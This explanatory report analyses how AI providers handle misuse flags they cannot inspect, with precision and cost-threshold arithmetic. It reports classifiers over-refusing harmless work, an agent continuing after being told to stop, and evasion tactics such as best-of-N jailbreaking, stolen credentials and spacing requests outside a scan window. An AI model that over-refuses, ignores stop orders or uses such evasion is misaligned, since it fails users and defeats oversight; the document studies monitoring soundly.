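# Resolving false positives from AI misuse flags when the provider cannot see the flagged content

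## What the provider receives when it cannot see the flagged content

Companies that sell access to large AI models set rules for their use and run software that checks customers' traffic for breaches. When the software finds a possible breach, it raises a flag, which is an automated report. Normally, an employee of the provider can then read the conversation and judge it. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each introduced a design for business customers that removes this human review. Software still processes the text and the provider still learns that a flag was raised, but none of its employees can read the flagged text.

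A false positive is a flag on use that the rules permit. People do legitimate work on the subjects that worry providers most. For example, security testers attack their own employers' systems, and vaccine researchers ask about pathogens. A provider can often clear a false positive by itself if it can read the conversation. Otherwise it depends on the customer, who holds the evidence but also has a stake in the answer. The provider still has the power to enforce its rules through a warning, restriction, suspension or ban.

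Northmere, an invented insurer, sends one million requests a month to a provider's model. One of its engineers has written permission to attack the company's claims website and report security holes. Over two evenings she sends 40 requests that ask the model to find and exploit weaknesses in the login page. On the second night the provider receives a flag that includes Northmere's account, the category "offensive cyber" and the severity "high", but omits the 40 requests, the model's answers and the letter that authorised the test. Northmere's security team gets a fuller alert and can search the company's logs, but nobody has yet asked the engineer, who could quickly explain the requests.

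### From text to a category and a score

A misuse classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that developers have trained on examples marked as permitted or forbidden. It takes text and returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1, for each kind of harm it covers. For requests from the invented Northmere, it might return 0.91 for offensive cyber and 0.02 for biological weapons. The provider sets a threshold, the score above which it takes a given action. With a threshold of 0.8, the first score raises a flag and the second does not. The provider then receives the name of the category and perhaps the score, and the text itself can stay where it is.

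A flag's score is easily confused with its severity. The score is how strongly the classifier's output points to misuse, and the severity is how much harm would follow if the classifier were right. A vague question about nerve agents can have a high severity and a low score, so someone who receives only the severity cannot tell how likely misuse is.

Older systems score each exchange separately and then discard it. Both companies now argue that this misses the worst cases. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists people who repeatedly probe the company's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. It also lists a case with no malicious user, in which an AI agent carries on after its user has told it to stop. To catch any of these, software has to compare many exchanges, so somebody has to store them.

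### Why the text may be missing

Many business customers had bought zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request, subject to stated exceptions. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic now calls its original version "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from the newer kind described below. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers, so that it can enforce its usage policy. A flag can therefore remain on record after Anthropic has deleted the flagged text, and if the customer kept no logs either, nobody can check whether the flag was correct.

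Text may also be kept where the provider cannot read it, either in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys only the customer holds. Both of the new designs work this way. A third possibility is to run the model and a classifier on the customer's own premises. The provider then learns only what that software sends out, and the customer could in principle block the report altogether. In the two designs here, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still run on their own servers or a cloud company's, and only the stored record moves.

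### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Anthropic first tried to solve the storage problem by keeping the text itself. Since 9 June 2026, its policy *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The first were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, though Fable has extra safeguards. The requirement applied on every platform that offered Covered Models, including to organisations that otherwise had zero data retention (ZDR).

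The company's leading example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Any single variation may look like an odd request that the model refused, but a few hundred together are hard to mistake for anything but an attack. Anthropic made the same argument about state espionage and data extortion, where an operation is spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later added the example of stolen credentials. A thief who uses a bank's access key sends requests that look like the bank's, and only a change in behaviour over time reveals the theft.

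These are good reasons to store traffic for some period, but they don't explain why that period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes this gap. Anthropic argues only that it needs the data "for a meaningful period of time".

Under this rule, no Anthropic employee has access to the retained conversations by default. When an automated system flags one, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that the reviewer cannot alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. In the invented Northmere case, a reviewer could have opened the 40 requests, noticed that the target was Northmere's own website and perhaps closed the matter that day. Regulated customers objected less to review itself than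 to outsiders doing it, and that objection shaped what came next.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. It keeps the existing checks on each separate exchange and adds a process that begins with storing the content. In the version for ZDR customers, the customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the content under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of those keys.

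Automated systems then review related exchanges together. When they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives what it calls a "narrowly defined signal" about the type of activity. The diagram in its announcement lists the signal's contents as category and severity. The customer can investigate using the information in its own systems. OpenAI's staff see the relevant material only if the customer chooses to send it, to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

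OpenAI also says it can use the signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary. The announcement doesn't require the company to wait for the customer's explanation first. So OpenAI could in principle restrict the invented customer Northmere based on two labels, "offensive cyber" and "high", neither of which shows how confident the classifier was. OpenAI may well receive a confidence figure too, or ask the customer before it acts, but it hasn't publicly promised to do either.

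The preview gives few details about how the system works. In August OpenAI was testing it with early customers and planned to begin the rollout and share a technical white paper in September. No press report of that paper has turned up, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't release it, since the company might have given it directly to customers.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

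Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, it gave those customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which suspended the 30-day retention rule for them. Under EFS, customers must again retain prompts and responses for 30 days, but in their own cloud accounts and under their own encryption keys, Metz reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

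With each request, the system writes an encrypted record, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, to the customer's storage. A record can contain the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning, according to *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame that draws on Anthropic's EFS documentation. Automated software scans a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials.

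When the software finds such signs, it creates a Safety Case, which here means the record of a flag and not the structured argument that a system is safe, as the phrase means in engineering. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) says the record includes harm categories, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer's security team can collect the case from cloud storage or through a programming interface and feed it into the monitoring software it already uses for other security alerts. The team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

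That review is harder because, according to Exame's account of the documentation, the customer's staff cannot read the sealed records directly, even though the customer owns the storage and the keys. A transcript identifier would therefore point the team at the invented Northmere to a record that the company holds but the team cannot open directly. To see what its engineer typed, the team would need either its own logs of the same traffic or a tool supplied by Anthropic.

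What Anthropic receives is less clear than what the customer receives. The September announcement described flags as going directly to the customer, but according to the November accounts, Anthropic also receives some information. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that the company gets an alert without access to the related data. Abdullahi describes what Anthropic gets as "monitoring metadata". Neither account lists the fields in the alert or metadata. Since the customer reports its conclusion on a case back to Anthropic, the company presumably knows at least that the case exists and which customer it concerns. It is reasonable to guess that Anthropic also sees the harm category, as OpenAI does, but no source confirms this.

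Press accounts also differ on who runs the scan. Metz, citing Turow, wrote that Anthropic software "run by the cloud service" would perform occasional 15-minute scans. Engadget reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic does the checks itself, but it was paraphrasing Bloomberg's story, so its version is not independent evidence. The answer probably depends on how the customer buys access. According to Pogorelec, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, and on the version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic's documentation lists the cloud company as the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf, for those two routes. Anthropic is the processor for its own interface, Claude Platform on AWS and the version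 in Google Cloud that it manages, so it probably runs the scan there. The 15 minutes could be how long a scan lasts, how often it happens or how much traffic it covers. Anthropic gives no such figure in its retention documentation.

EFS does not always prevent Anthropic's staff from seeing flagged content. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, each off until the customer turns it on. A company that turned on only customer-owned storage apparently would not exclude Anthropic's reviewers. EFS also does not cover some features. Files that a customer uploads through the Files API stay with Anthropic until the customer deletes them or they expire, and data from the code execution tool can stay for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block such features. Under the EFS form of ZDR, however, the batch service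 does not accept new jobs, and Anthropic's hosted agent service does not run sessions.

Under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", Anthropic reserves the right to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems have flagged them, even for customers with ZDR. This seems to conflict with Pogorelec's report that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners retain copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. Anthropic may have carried the clause over from Legacy ZDR without narrowing it. But as written, it covers the content that EFS is supposed to keep from Anthropic, so a customer would want its contract to state whether Anthropic can retain flagged content.

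### When cloud staff can read the flag

When a customer uses Claude through a cloud company, the people who can read a flagged conversation may work for that company, not Anthropic. The table shows the arrangements for Covered Models in late 2026.

| Route | Who holds the retained text | Whose staff may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, or Claude Platform on AWS, with 30-day retention | Anthropic | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
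| Amazon Bedrock with 30-day retention | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google, with 30-day retention | Google Cloud | Depends on Google's own terms, to which Anthropic refers customers |
| Microsoft Foundry with 30-day retention | Probably Anthropic, which is the data processor | Probably Anthropic's reviewers |
| EFS with fully automated review | The customer, in its own cloud account | No staff of Anthropic or the cloud company |

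Amazon's terms are the most explicit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon retains all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection, and that its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Customers eligible for EFS have ZDR on Bedrock until 31 December 2026, after which the 30-day retention applies to them too. AWS still describes customer-held keys and storage as planned, although Pogorelec reports that EFS is already available on Bedrock. On AWS's wording, an eligible customer that has not set up EFS by the end of 2026 would go from having no flagged text stored to having flagged text that Amazon's staff may read.

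Microsoft's customers have less choice for now. Anthropic plans to support EFS on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, but did not include it in the November beta. Retention on Foundry applies to a whole Azure subscription, so an organisation with ZDR has to create a second subscription to use Covered Models.

### Staff and software

No arrangement of this kind covers images of suspected child sexual abuse. Even for ZDR customers, OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible abuse material, and its staff review and report them, because the law requires providers to report apparent cases. OpenAI notes that other developers of frontier models have the same duty, and Anthropic's terms let it retain data where the law requires it. OpenAI mentions only images in its exception. This is the only category in which a provider's own employees can still view and clear a false positive.

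For everything else, both companies promise that people at the provider cannot read the text, but they don't promise the same about software. Ordinary classifiers cannot score encrypted text, so the monitoring program has to decrypt the stored records first, on a machine that the provider or a cloud company operates. Access rules, keys and audit logs keep employees out, provided somebody configures them all correctly. These controls can be strong protection, and banks rely on similar ones every day. Still, the companies are promising less than "nobody but the customer can see this", which is how a hurried reader might understand "zero data retention".

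The banks that advised Anthropic distinguished automated review from human review. Scott DePasquale heads the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. In a statement in Anthropic's announcement, also quoted by Help Net Security, he said that eight of those members had worked with Anthropic to define, among other things, "what automated review can and cannot see" and when a human may ever look. The distinction also matters for false positives, because a provider could run a second, slower and more careful classifier over flagged text before anyone acts, without an employee reading it. Neither company's announcement mentions such a step.

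Metz reports that OpenAI is running an early trial of private inference, which would go further by hiding prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its technology processes them. Little else about the trial is public. A classifier could still monitor the content by running inside the same protected environment and releasing only a category. If it did, a provider receiving a flag would be in much the same position as under Private Safety Processing, with a stronger guarantee that nobody had looked at the content.

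### What the companies have not disclosed

Most of the details missing from the public record are ones someone would need to contest a flag. OpenAI has not described what its "full" alert contains or how it assigns severity. Anthropic has not announced the length of its rolling window. Help Net Security noted that this length matters for judging how far apart an attacker could space requests to escape notice. It also matters to honest customers. In the invented Northmere example, the engineer worked over two evenings. A system that compares a month of traffic might classify that work as part of a regular testing schedule, while one that compares an hour would classify it as a burst of attacks.

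Neither announcement specifies which severity levels lead to which responses, or how long a customer has to reply before the provider acts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about handling false positives beyond inviting customers to appeal and share information. Anthropic's announcement gives slightly more detail. It describes "clearing false positives" as work for human reviewers and assigns it to the customer's staff. Neither company's announcement gives a false positive rate, the share of permitted requests that get flagged. Even a very small rate would regularly produce flags like Northmere's for a customer that sends a million requests a month.

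## How likely such a flag is to be wrong

The flag on Northmere, the invented insurer, gives the category "offensive cyber" and the severity "high". At least three different events could produce those labels. The classifier could have misclassified harmless text, for example when a claims handler pastes in a policyholder's account of a hacked laptop and asks for a summary. It could have correctly detected an attack that the company had authorised, as Northmere had authorised its engineer's. Or someone could have stolen the engineer's access key and used it to attack somebody else's website through Northmere's account. In that last case the misuse is real, but Northmere is a victim of it, so a provider that banned the company would be punishing the wrong party.

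| What happened at the invented Northmere | False positive? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misread harmless text | Yes | The text |
| The engineer attacked the company's own site with permission | Yes, if the provider's rules allow authorised testing | The text and the letter of permission |
| A thief used the engineer's key | No, but the customer is not to blame | Login records, network addresses and the engineer's own account of her evening |

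Severity doesn't distinguish these cases, because a working exploit for a login page is equally dangerous in a summary of the engineer's test and in the thief's notes.

A flag's category helps a little, because Anthropic's software also looks for stolen credentials and could in principle give theft as the category. Anthropic says credential theft was behind some of the attempted misuse it saw in the months before September 2026. But a thief whose requests look like an ordinary attack might well trigger an ordinary cyber flag.

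A category is more informative to someone who also knows the customer's business. Northmere employs security testers, as most large companies do, but it has no laboratory. A biology flag on its account would therefore suggest a misreading or a theft, while a cyber flag could have any of the three explanations. A biology flag would be more ambiguous for a vaccine maker, which does have laboratories.

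The provider also has some records of its own, such as what OpenAI's documentation calls "system data", which includes account information and usage statistics but no customer content. A sudden jump in volume at an odd hour might suggest a stolen key, although an engineer testing in the evening to avoid disturbing customers would produce much the same pattern. These records can help the provider judge how likely theft is, but not whether the flagged content was misread or was part of authorised work. Telling those two apart requires the text, and even the text may not mention the permission.

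### From the error rate to the precision

Precision, the share of flagged requests that are misuse, depends on three rates. The base rate, b, is the share of all requests that are misuse. The detection rate, d, is the share of misuse that the classifier flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of permitted requests that it flags.

Take N requests. Of these, N × b are misuse, and the classifier flags N × b × d of them. The other N × (1 − b) are permitted, and the classifier flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels N and leaves

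precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

which is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Suppose that Northmere, an invented example, has 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 20 are misuse. Suppose also that the classifier detects 90% of misuse and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. It would then raise 18 true flags and about 500 false ones, which is 0.05% of the 999,980 permitted requests. Its precision would be 18 divided by 518, or about 3.5%. Northmere would get about 17 flags a day, with about 28 false flags for every true one.

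A flag multiplies the odds of misuse by d/f, here 1,800, which is strong evidence by most standards. But the odds started at about 1 to 50,000, so the flag raises them to only about 1 to 28. This surprises people because a classifier that wrongly flags only one permitted request in 2,000 sounds reliable.

Northmere's precision depends much more on the false positive rate and the base rate of misuse than on the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise precision only from 3.5% to 3.8%. A false positive rate ten times lower would raise it to about 26%, and so would ten times as much misuse. In a month when nobody misused the account, every flag would be false, however good the classifier. The base rate is the hardest of the three to measure, because it includes misuse that nobody caught.

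The 3.5% is the chance that the misuse is real. The chance that the customer is responsible is lower, because some real misuse will be committed by people who have stolen access to the customer's account.

### Adding a second check

A second, slower classifier could improve these odds by rechecking the flags. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, about 16 of Northmere's 18 true flags and 10 of its 500 false flags remain. Precision rises to about 62%, and the security team gets less than one flag a day. However, the two stages together detect 81% of misuse instead of 90%. Whether 62% is enough to suspend an account or only to ask a question depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

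Anthropic already uses two stages in the classifiers that block dangerous answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that scores every exchange with a probe, a classifier that takes very little compute because it uses the model's internal activity. In the paper's test, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Together the two stages would have refused 0.05% of traffic, so the second would have allowed more than 99% of what it received.

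That comparison makes the invented 2% look easier than it is, because most of the 5.5% were probably easy cases. After two stages, the only flags left are those that two different models marked as suspicious, so a further check would have to work on harder cases.

A second opinion also adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Encouragingly, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But they measured this on attempts to defeat the safeguards, and the pattern may differ for permitted requests.

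Authorised work is a bigger problem, because a second classifier reads the same text and should also flag a real attack on a login page, even if the attack is authorised. Suppose 100 of Northmere's 500 false flags came from authorised testing, and the second check kept 90% of those, as it does for real misuse. It would keep 90 flags on authorised tests, 8 on misread text and the 16 true ones. Precision would then be about 14%, not 62%. The gain from a second check therefore depends heavily on why the first one was wrong, and a provider that cannot see the text has no direct way to find out.

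### Flags on patterns

All of these figures are for single requests. The newer systems compare requests with one another, so a flag may concern a session, an account or several weeks of traffic. Each of those units needs its own base rate, detection rate and false positive rate. The engineer's flag is probably based on her 40 requests taken together, so neither the 3.5% nor the 62% strictly applies to it.

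The false positive rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per request or per batch of requests. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of permitted requests, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n permitted requests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 0.05%, that chance is 4.9% for 100 requests and 39% for 1,000. A system that opened a case whenever any request in a batch of 1,000 scored too high would therefore wrongly flag about two in five innocent batches.

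A sensible designer would require several suspicious requests before opening a case. Under the same assumption, three or more mistakes in 1,000 requests happen only about 1.4% of the time. This works well against misreadings, which are likely to be scattered, but it doesn't help the engineer. Her requests all concern the same login page, so if one scores high, the others probably will too. Flags on patterns therefore probably include fewer misreadings and a larger share of authorised work than flags on single requests.

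OpenAI expects the broader context to help distinguish legitimate activity from misuse. It may help when the text shows whose website is under attack or mentions the test. Neither system's announcement included error rates for flags of this kind. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, so the paper the company promised for September exists, and it would be the natural place to publish those rates.

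### The error rates that Anthropic has published

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which developers train on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. The versions in the two papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not cyberattacks, so the papers give no rate for a flag like Northmere's.

The first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), tested the system on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few extra refusals, another sample of the same size could easily have shown an increase a quarter larger or smaller.

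Cunningham and colleagues ran their newer system silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, a sevenfold drop, but the better classifier can explain only part of it, because their own table gives 0.073% for the older design on production traffic. The rest probably comes from differences in the traffic, in the threshold, and in whether the researchers counted conversations or queries.

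None of these rates counts only verified mistakes. The 0.05% includes every refusal, and some of those must have been correct. This makes little difference where misuse is very rare. In the Northmere example, the false positive rate is 0.05%, and 0.052% of all requests are flagged. For practical purposes, then, the published figure is an upper limit on how often the system wrongly refused permitted queries in the traffic it covers.

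A provider also partly chooses its false positive rate. In earlier tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A lower threshold would have caught more misuse but refused more innocent people. They let the first stage of their system flag far more traffic, because a flag there only leads to another check. A provider could apply the same reasoning to flags that only lead to a question for the customer, and would then flag many more requests than it refuses.

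Detection rates are harder to apply to ordinary traffic because researchers measure them on deliberate attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to obtain weapons information, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. An employee who misuses a company account may be much clumsier than those testers, or may write requests that look much more like normal work. The 90% in the Northmere example is an assumption that no published figure could replace.

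Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology blog, reports Anthropic's early estimate that Claude Fable 5's classifier triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, at which point the system falls back to another model. This is a share of sessions, which can each contain many requests, whereas the 0.05% figure is a rate per request. As the calculation for patterns showed, a classifier with an error rate of 0.05% per request would trigger wrongly in 4.9% of sessions of 100 requests. Fable's sessions may be much shorter than that, and its classifiers cover more subjects, so the two figures don't show which classifier is more accurate.

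### False alarms reported in 2026

After the release of Claude Opus 4.7, developers and researchers complained of a surge of false positives from the classifier that enforces Anthropic's usage policy, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The model had blocked their harmless requests.

Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards "sometimes catch harmless requests", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The article also reports that some customers and researchers were blocked on their very first message. Anthropic's 5% figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions in which the safeguards trigger for any reason, and the headline misleadingly applies it to greetings alone.

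Anthropic's support pages for Fable 5 apparently warned that the safeguards might affect authorised security testing, benign biology research, medical imaging, diagnostics, clinical questions and basic biology teaching. This account comes from *When AI guardrails block legitimate research* (2026), published by a company that sells an alternative to providers' safeguards and so has a reason to stress their faults. The list is plausible, though, and covers both the penetration tester and the vaccine laboratory.

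Developers also told Tech Jacks Solutions about flags on system configuration prompts and on questions about the structure of AI models. Those are everyday requests for someone who builds software on Fable 5.

These reports are anecdotal. The people who complain judged their own requests harmless, nobody has counted the cases, and users who had no problem had no reason to post. The reports are decent evidence of where false alarms occur but poor evidence of how often. They also concern blocks, which users notice at once. Anthropic has since made Fable's switch to another model visible to the user, but if a flag goes only to the provider and a security team, the person whose work caused it may never learn of it.

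### Why a general rate misleads a specialist

Tech Jacks Solutions reports that some developers objected that the 5% figure means little unless you know which queries are in the 5%. They have a point, and the Northmere example shows how far one user's rate can be above the average. Suppose a classifier scored the engineer's 40 requests one at a time and flagged 20 of them. Its false positive rate on her work would be 50%, a thousand times the average, yet those 20 flags would add only 0.002 percentage points to Northmere's overall rate.

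If Northmere were a security company and most of its staff did such work, its permitted requests would resemble attacks far more often. Suppose the false positive rate were ten times higher, at 0.5%. With the same classifier and the same amount of misuse, the 18 true flags would arrive among about 5,000 false ones, and the precision would fall from 3.5% to under 0.4%.

There is some direct evidence that science has this effect. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than a conventional classifier did, even though they had set both to refuse 0.1% of general conversations. In their final system, a second classifier re-examines whatever the probe escalates, which should remove some of these errors. But the 0.05% they report is an average over all of Sonnet 4.5's traffic, so it doesn't show how many errors remain on scientific requests.

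The base rate of misuse also varies between customers. It may be lower than the general public's at a laboratory that vets its staff, and much higher at a company whose access keys have leaked. To estimate what share of its flags are correct, a specialist customer would need the false positive rate on work like its own and at least a rough idea of how much misuse to expect, and a refusal rate from Claude.ai provides neither.

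### OpenAI's image classifier

A detection tool can become much more precise without catching less abuse. On 16 November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced a new tool for detecting uncatalogued abuse images. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that in early internal evaluations the tool cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as the existing system. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those the existing system flagged. This roughly follows from the first result, because if the number of true flags stays constant and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.9.

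El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's alerts as new abuse material in tests on production images. If that figure and the 48% describe comparable images, 72 of every 100 flags from the new tool are true and 28 are false. The old tool would have needed about 192 flags, 120 of them false, to find the same 72, so the new tool would have cut false flags by roughly three quarters.

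UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which relays a report from The Hill, instead reports that the tool falsely flags 48% fewer images. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. If only the false flags had fallen by 48%, a tool with 72% precision would be replacing one with 57%, which is far short of a doubling. The version in Kumari and El Observador fits the arithmetic better.

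OpenAI could measure the 72% because people reviewed the images. Its exception for suspected abuse images allows this review even under zero data retention (ZDR). For cyber flags on text that only the customer can read, OpenAI would have to estimate precision from the conclusions customers chose to report.

A measured average can hide large differences between groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) examined results by race from OpenAI's model card, a document that describes how a model performs and where it is weak. The main signal detected about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap, and note that without such figures an organisation cannot sensibly decide where to set a threshold or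 when to call in a human reviewer.

The gap is in detection, so it concerns abuse the tool misses, not innocent images it flags. But Rodriguez and colleagues also point to years of research that found demographic disparities in text moderation. A company's false positive rate may therefore depend on who its employees are and how they write, as well as what they work on.

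## Setting thresholds for ignoring, asking and suspending

At Northmere, the invented insurer, about 3.5% of raw flags are real misuse, and a second automated check might raise that to 62%. The right response also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and whether the provider can find out more before it acts.

### Choosing between two actions

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the usual rule for such decisions, which is to use the probabilities to calculate each action's expected loss and choose the action with the lowest. It can therefore be right to act on a suspicion that is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

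Let p be the probability that a flag is real misuse. Let C_fp be the cost of suspending a customer whose use was permitted, including the work that stops and the damage to trust. Let C_fn be the cost of leaving real misuse alone, which is the harm that a suspension would have prevented. Both should include costs to the customer and to outsiders as well as to the provider. Suspending costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average and ignoring costs p × C_fn, so suspending is cheaper when

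p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

In the invented Northmere case, suppose a wrongful suspension does 50 units of harm and missed misuse does 200. Only the ratio between them affects the threshold, which is 50/(50 + 200), or 20%. The provider would therefore ignore a flag with a 3.5% chance of being right and suspend on one with a 62% chance.

A provider needs less certainty to act on a more severe flag, even though severity doesn't indicate whether the flag is correct. The same applies to larger payments in Elkan's card example. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses it $20 if it is legitimate. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 34%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

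The short formula assumes that correct decisions have zero cost, which is often untrue. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines and finds this mistake in a well-known German credit dataset. The dataset's cost table assigns a cost to turning away a good borrower but none to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases.

The same mistake is easy to make with suspensions. Suppose 40 of the 50 comes from work stopping at Northmere. That work also stops if the misuse is real but one employee or a thief was responsible. A justified suspension then causes a loss of 40, and the threshold becomes 50 / (50 + 200 − 40), or about 24%. If a key was stolen, cancelling it might prevent the same harm without stopping everyone else's work, so a provider that considers only suspending or ignoring leaves out a better option.

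### Adding a question

If a provider's staff can read flagged text, they can review uncertain cases. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that authorised Microsoft employees assess flagged content from the Azure OpenAI service when the automated classification does not meet its confidence thresholds or the context is complex. A provider whose staff cannot read the text can ask the customer to review it instead.

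Suppose that a review always reaches the right answer and causes a loss of 5, mostly in the customer's staff time. The expected loss is then 5 from asking, whatever the probability p, compared with 200p from ignoring and 50(1 − p) from suspending. Asking is therefore better than ignoring when p is above 2.5%, and better than suspending when p is below 90%. The provider should ask when p is between these two thresholds, which replace the single threshold of 20%.

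Asking is most useful at 20%, where ignoring and suspending have the same expected loss of 40. Asking has a loss of 5, so it reduces the expected loss by 35. The reduction is 14 at 62% and only 2 at 3.5%. A perfectly reliable review is worth requesting at some probability unless the loss from requesting it exceeds 40.

The small saving at 3.5% is a reason to filter flags before asking about them. In the example, asking Northmere about all 518 raw flags in a month would cost about 2,590. If a second classifier first cut them to about 26, asking would cost about 130. The classifier would also discard about two true flags, at a cost of about 360, bringing the total to about 490.

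### When the customer clears real misuse

These results assume a perfect review, which a customer with a stake in the answer may not provide. Suppose Northmere wrongly clears 30% of real misuse but never confirms misuse that did not happen. Asking then costs 5 + 0.3 × 200p, or 5 + 60p. The table uses three probabilities from the running example. One of them, 14%, is the precision after a second check when many false flags come from authorised security tests.

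| Chance that the flag is real misuse | Ignore | Ask, perfect review | Ask, 30% of misuse cleared | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 7.0 | 5 | 7.1 | 48 |
| 14% | 28 | 5 | 13 | 43 |
| 62% | 124 | 5 | 42 | 19 |

The range in which asking is best shrinks from 2.5–90% to about 3.6–41%. At 62%, the best action therefore changes from asking to suspending, and at 3.5%, asking becomes very slightly worse than ignoring.

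In general, if the review costs r and misses a share m of real misuse, asking is best when p lies between

r / ((1 − m) × C_fn) and (C_fp − r) / (C_fp + m × C_fn)

The reliability of the customer's review mostly affects the upper limit. At a 62% chance of misuse, asking is better than suspending only if Northmere's review misses less than about 11% of real misuse. Near 20%, asking would cost 25 even if the review missed half of all misuse, while ignoring or suspending would each cost 40. A provider that doubts a customer's honesty therefore still has good reason to ask about uncertain flags, but not to let the customer's answer decide cases that already look like misuse.

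Waiting for an answer has a similar effect to missing a case, because harm can continue in the meantime. If 30% of the harm would occur before Northmere replied, the expected loss would be 5 + 60p even with a perfect review, the same as in the table.

The customer may also not reply. AWS tells Bedrock customers that it may ask about their use when its software identifies a potential violation, and that it may suspend those who do not respond. It sends the request to the email address on the account. Silence is some evidence of misuse, but perhaps not much. Suppose that half of misusers ignore such an email and a tenth of honest customers never see it. Silence then multiplies the odds of misuse by five, which raises its probability from 3.5% to about 15%. This is still below the 20% threshold, so it would be better to try another contact than to suspend the account.

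### Different thresholds for different customers

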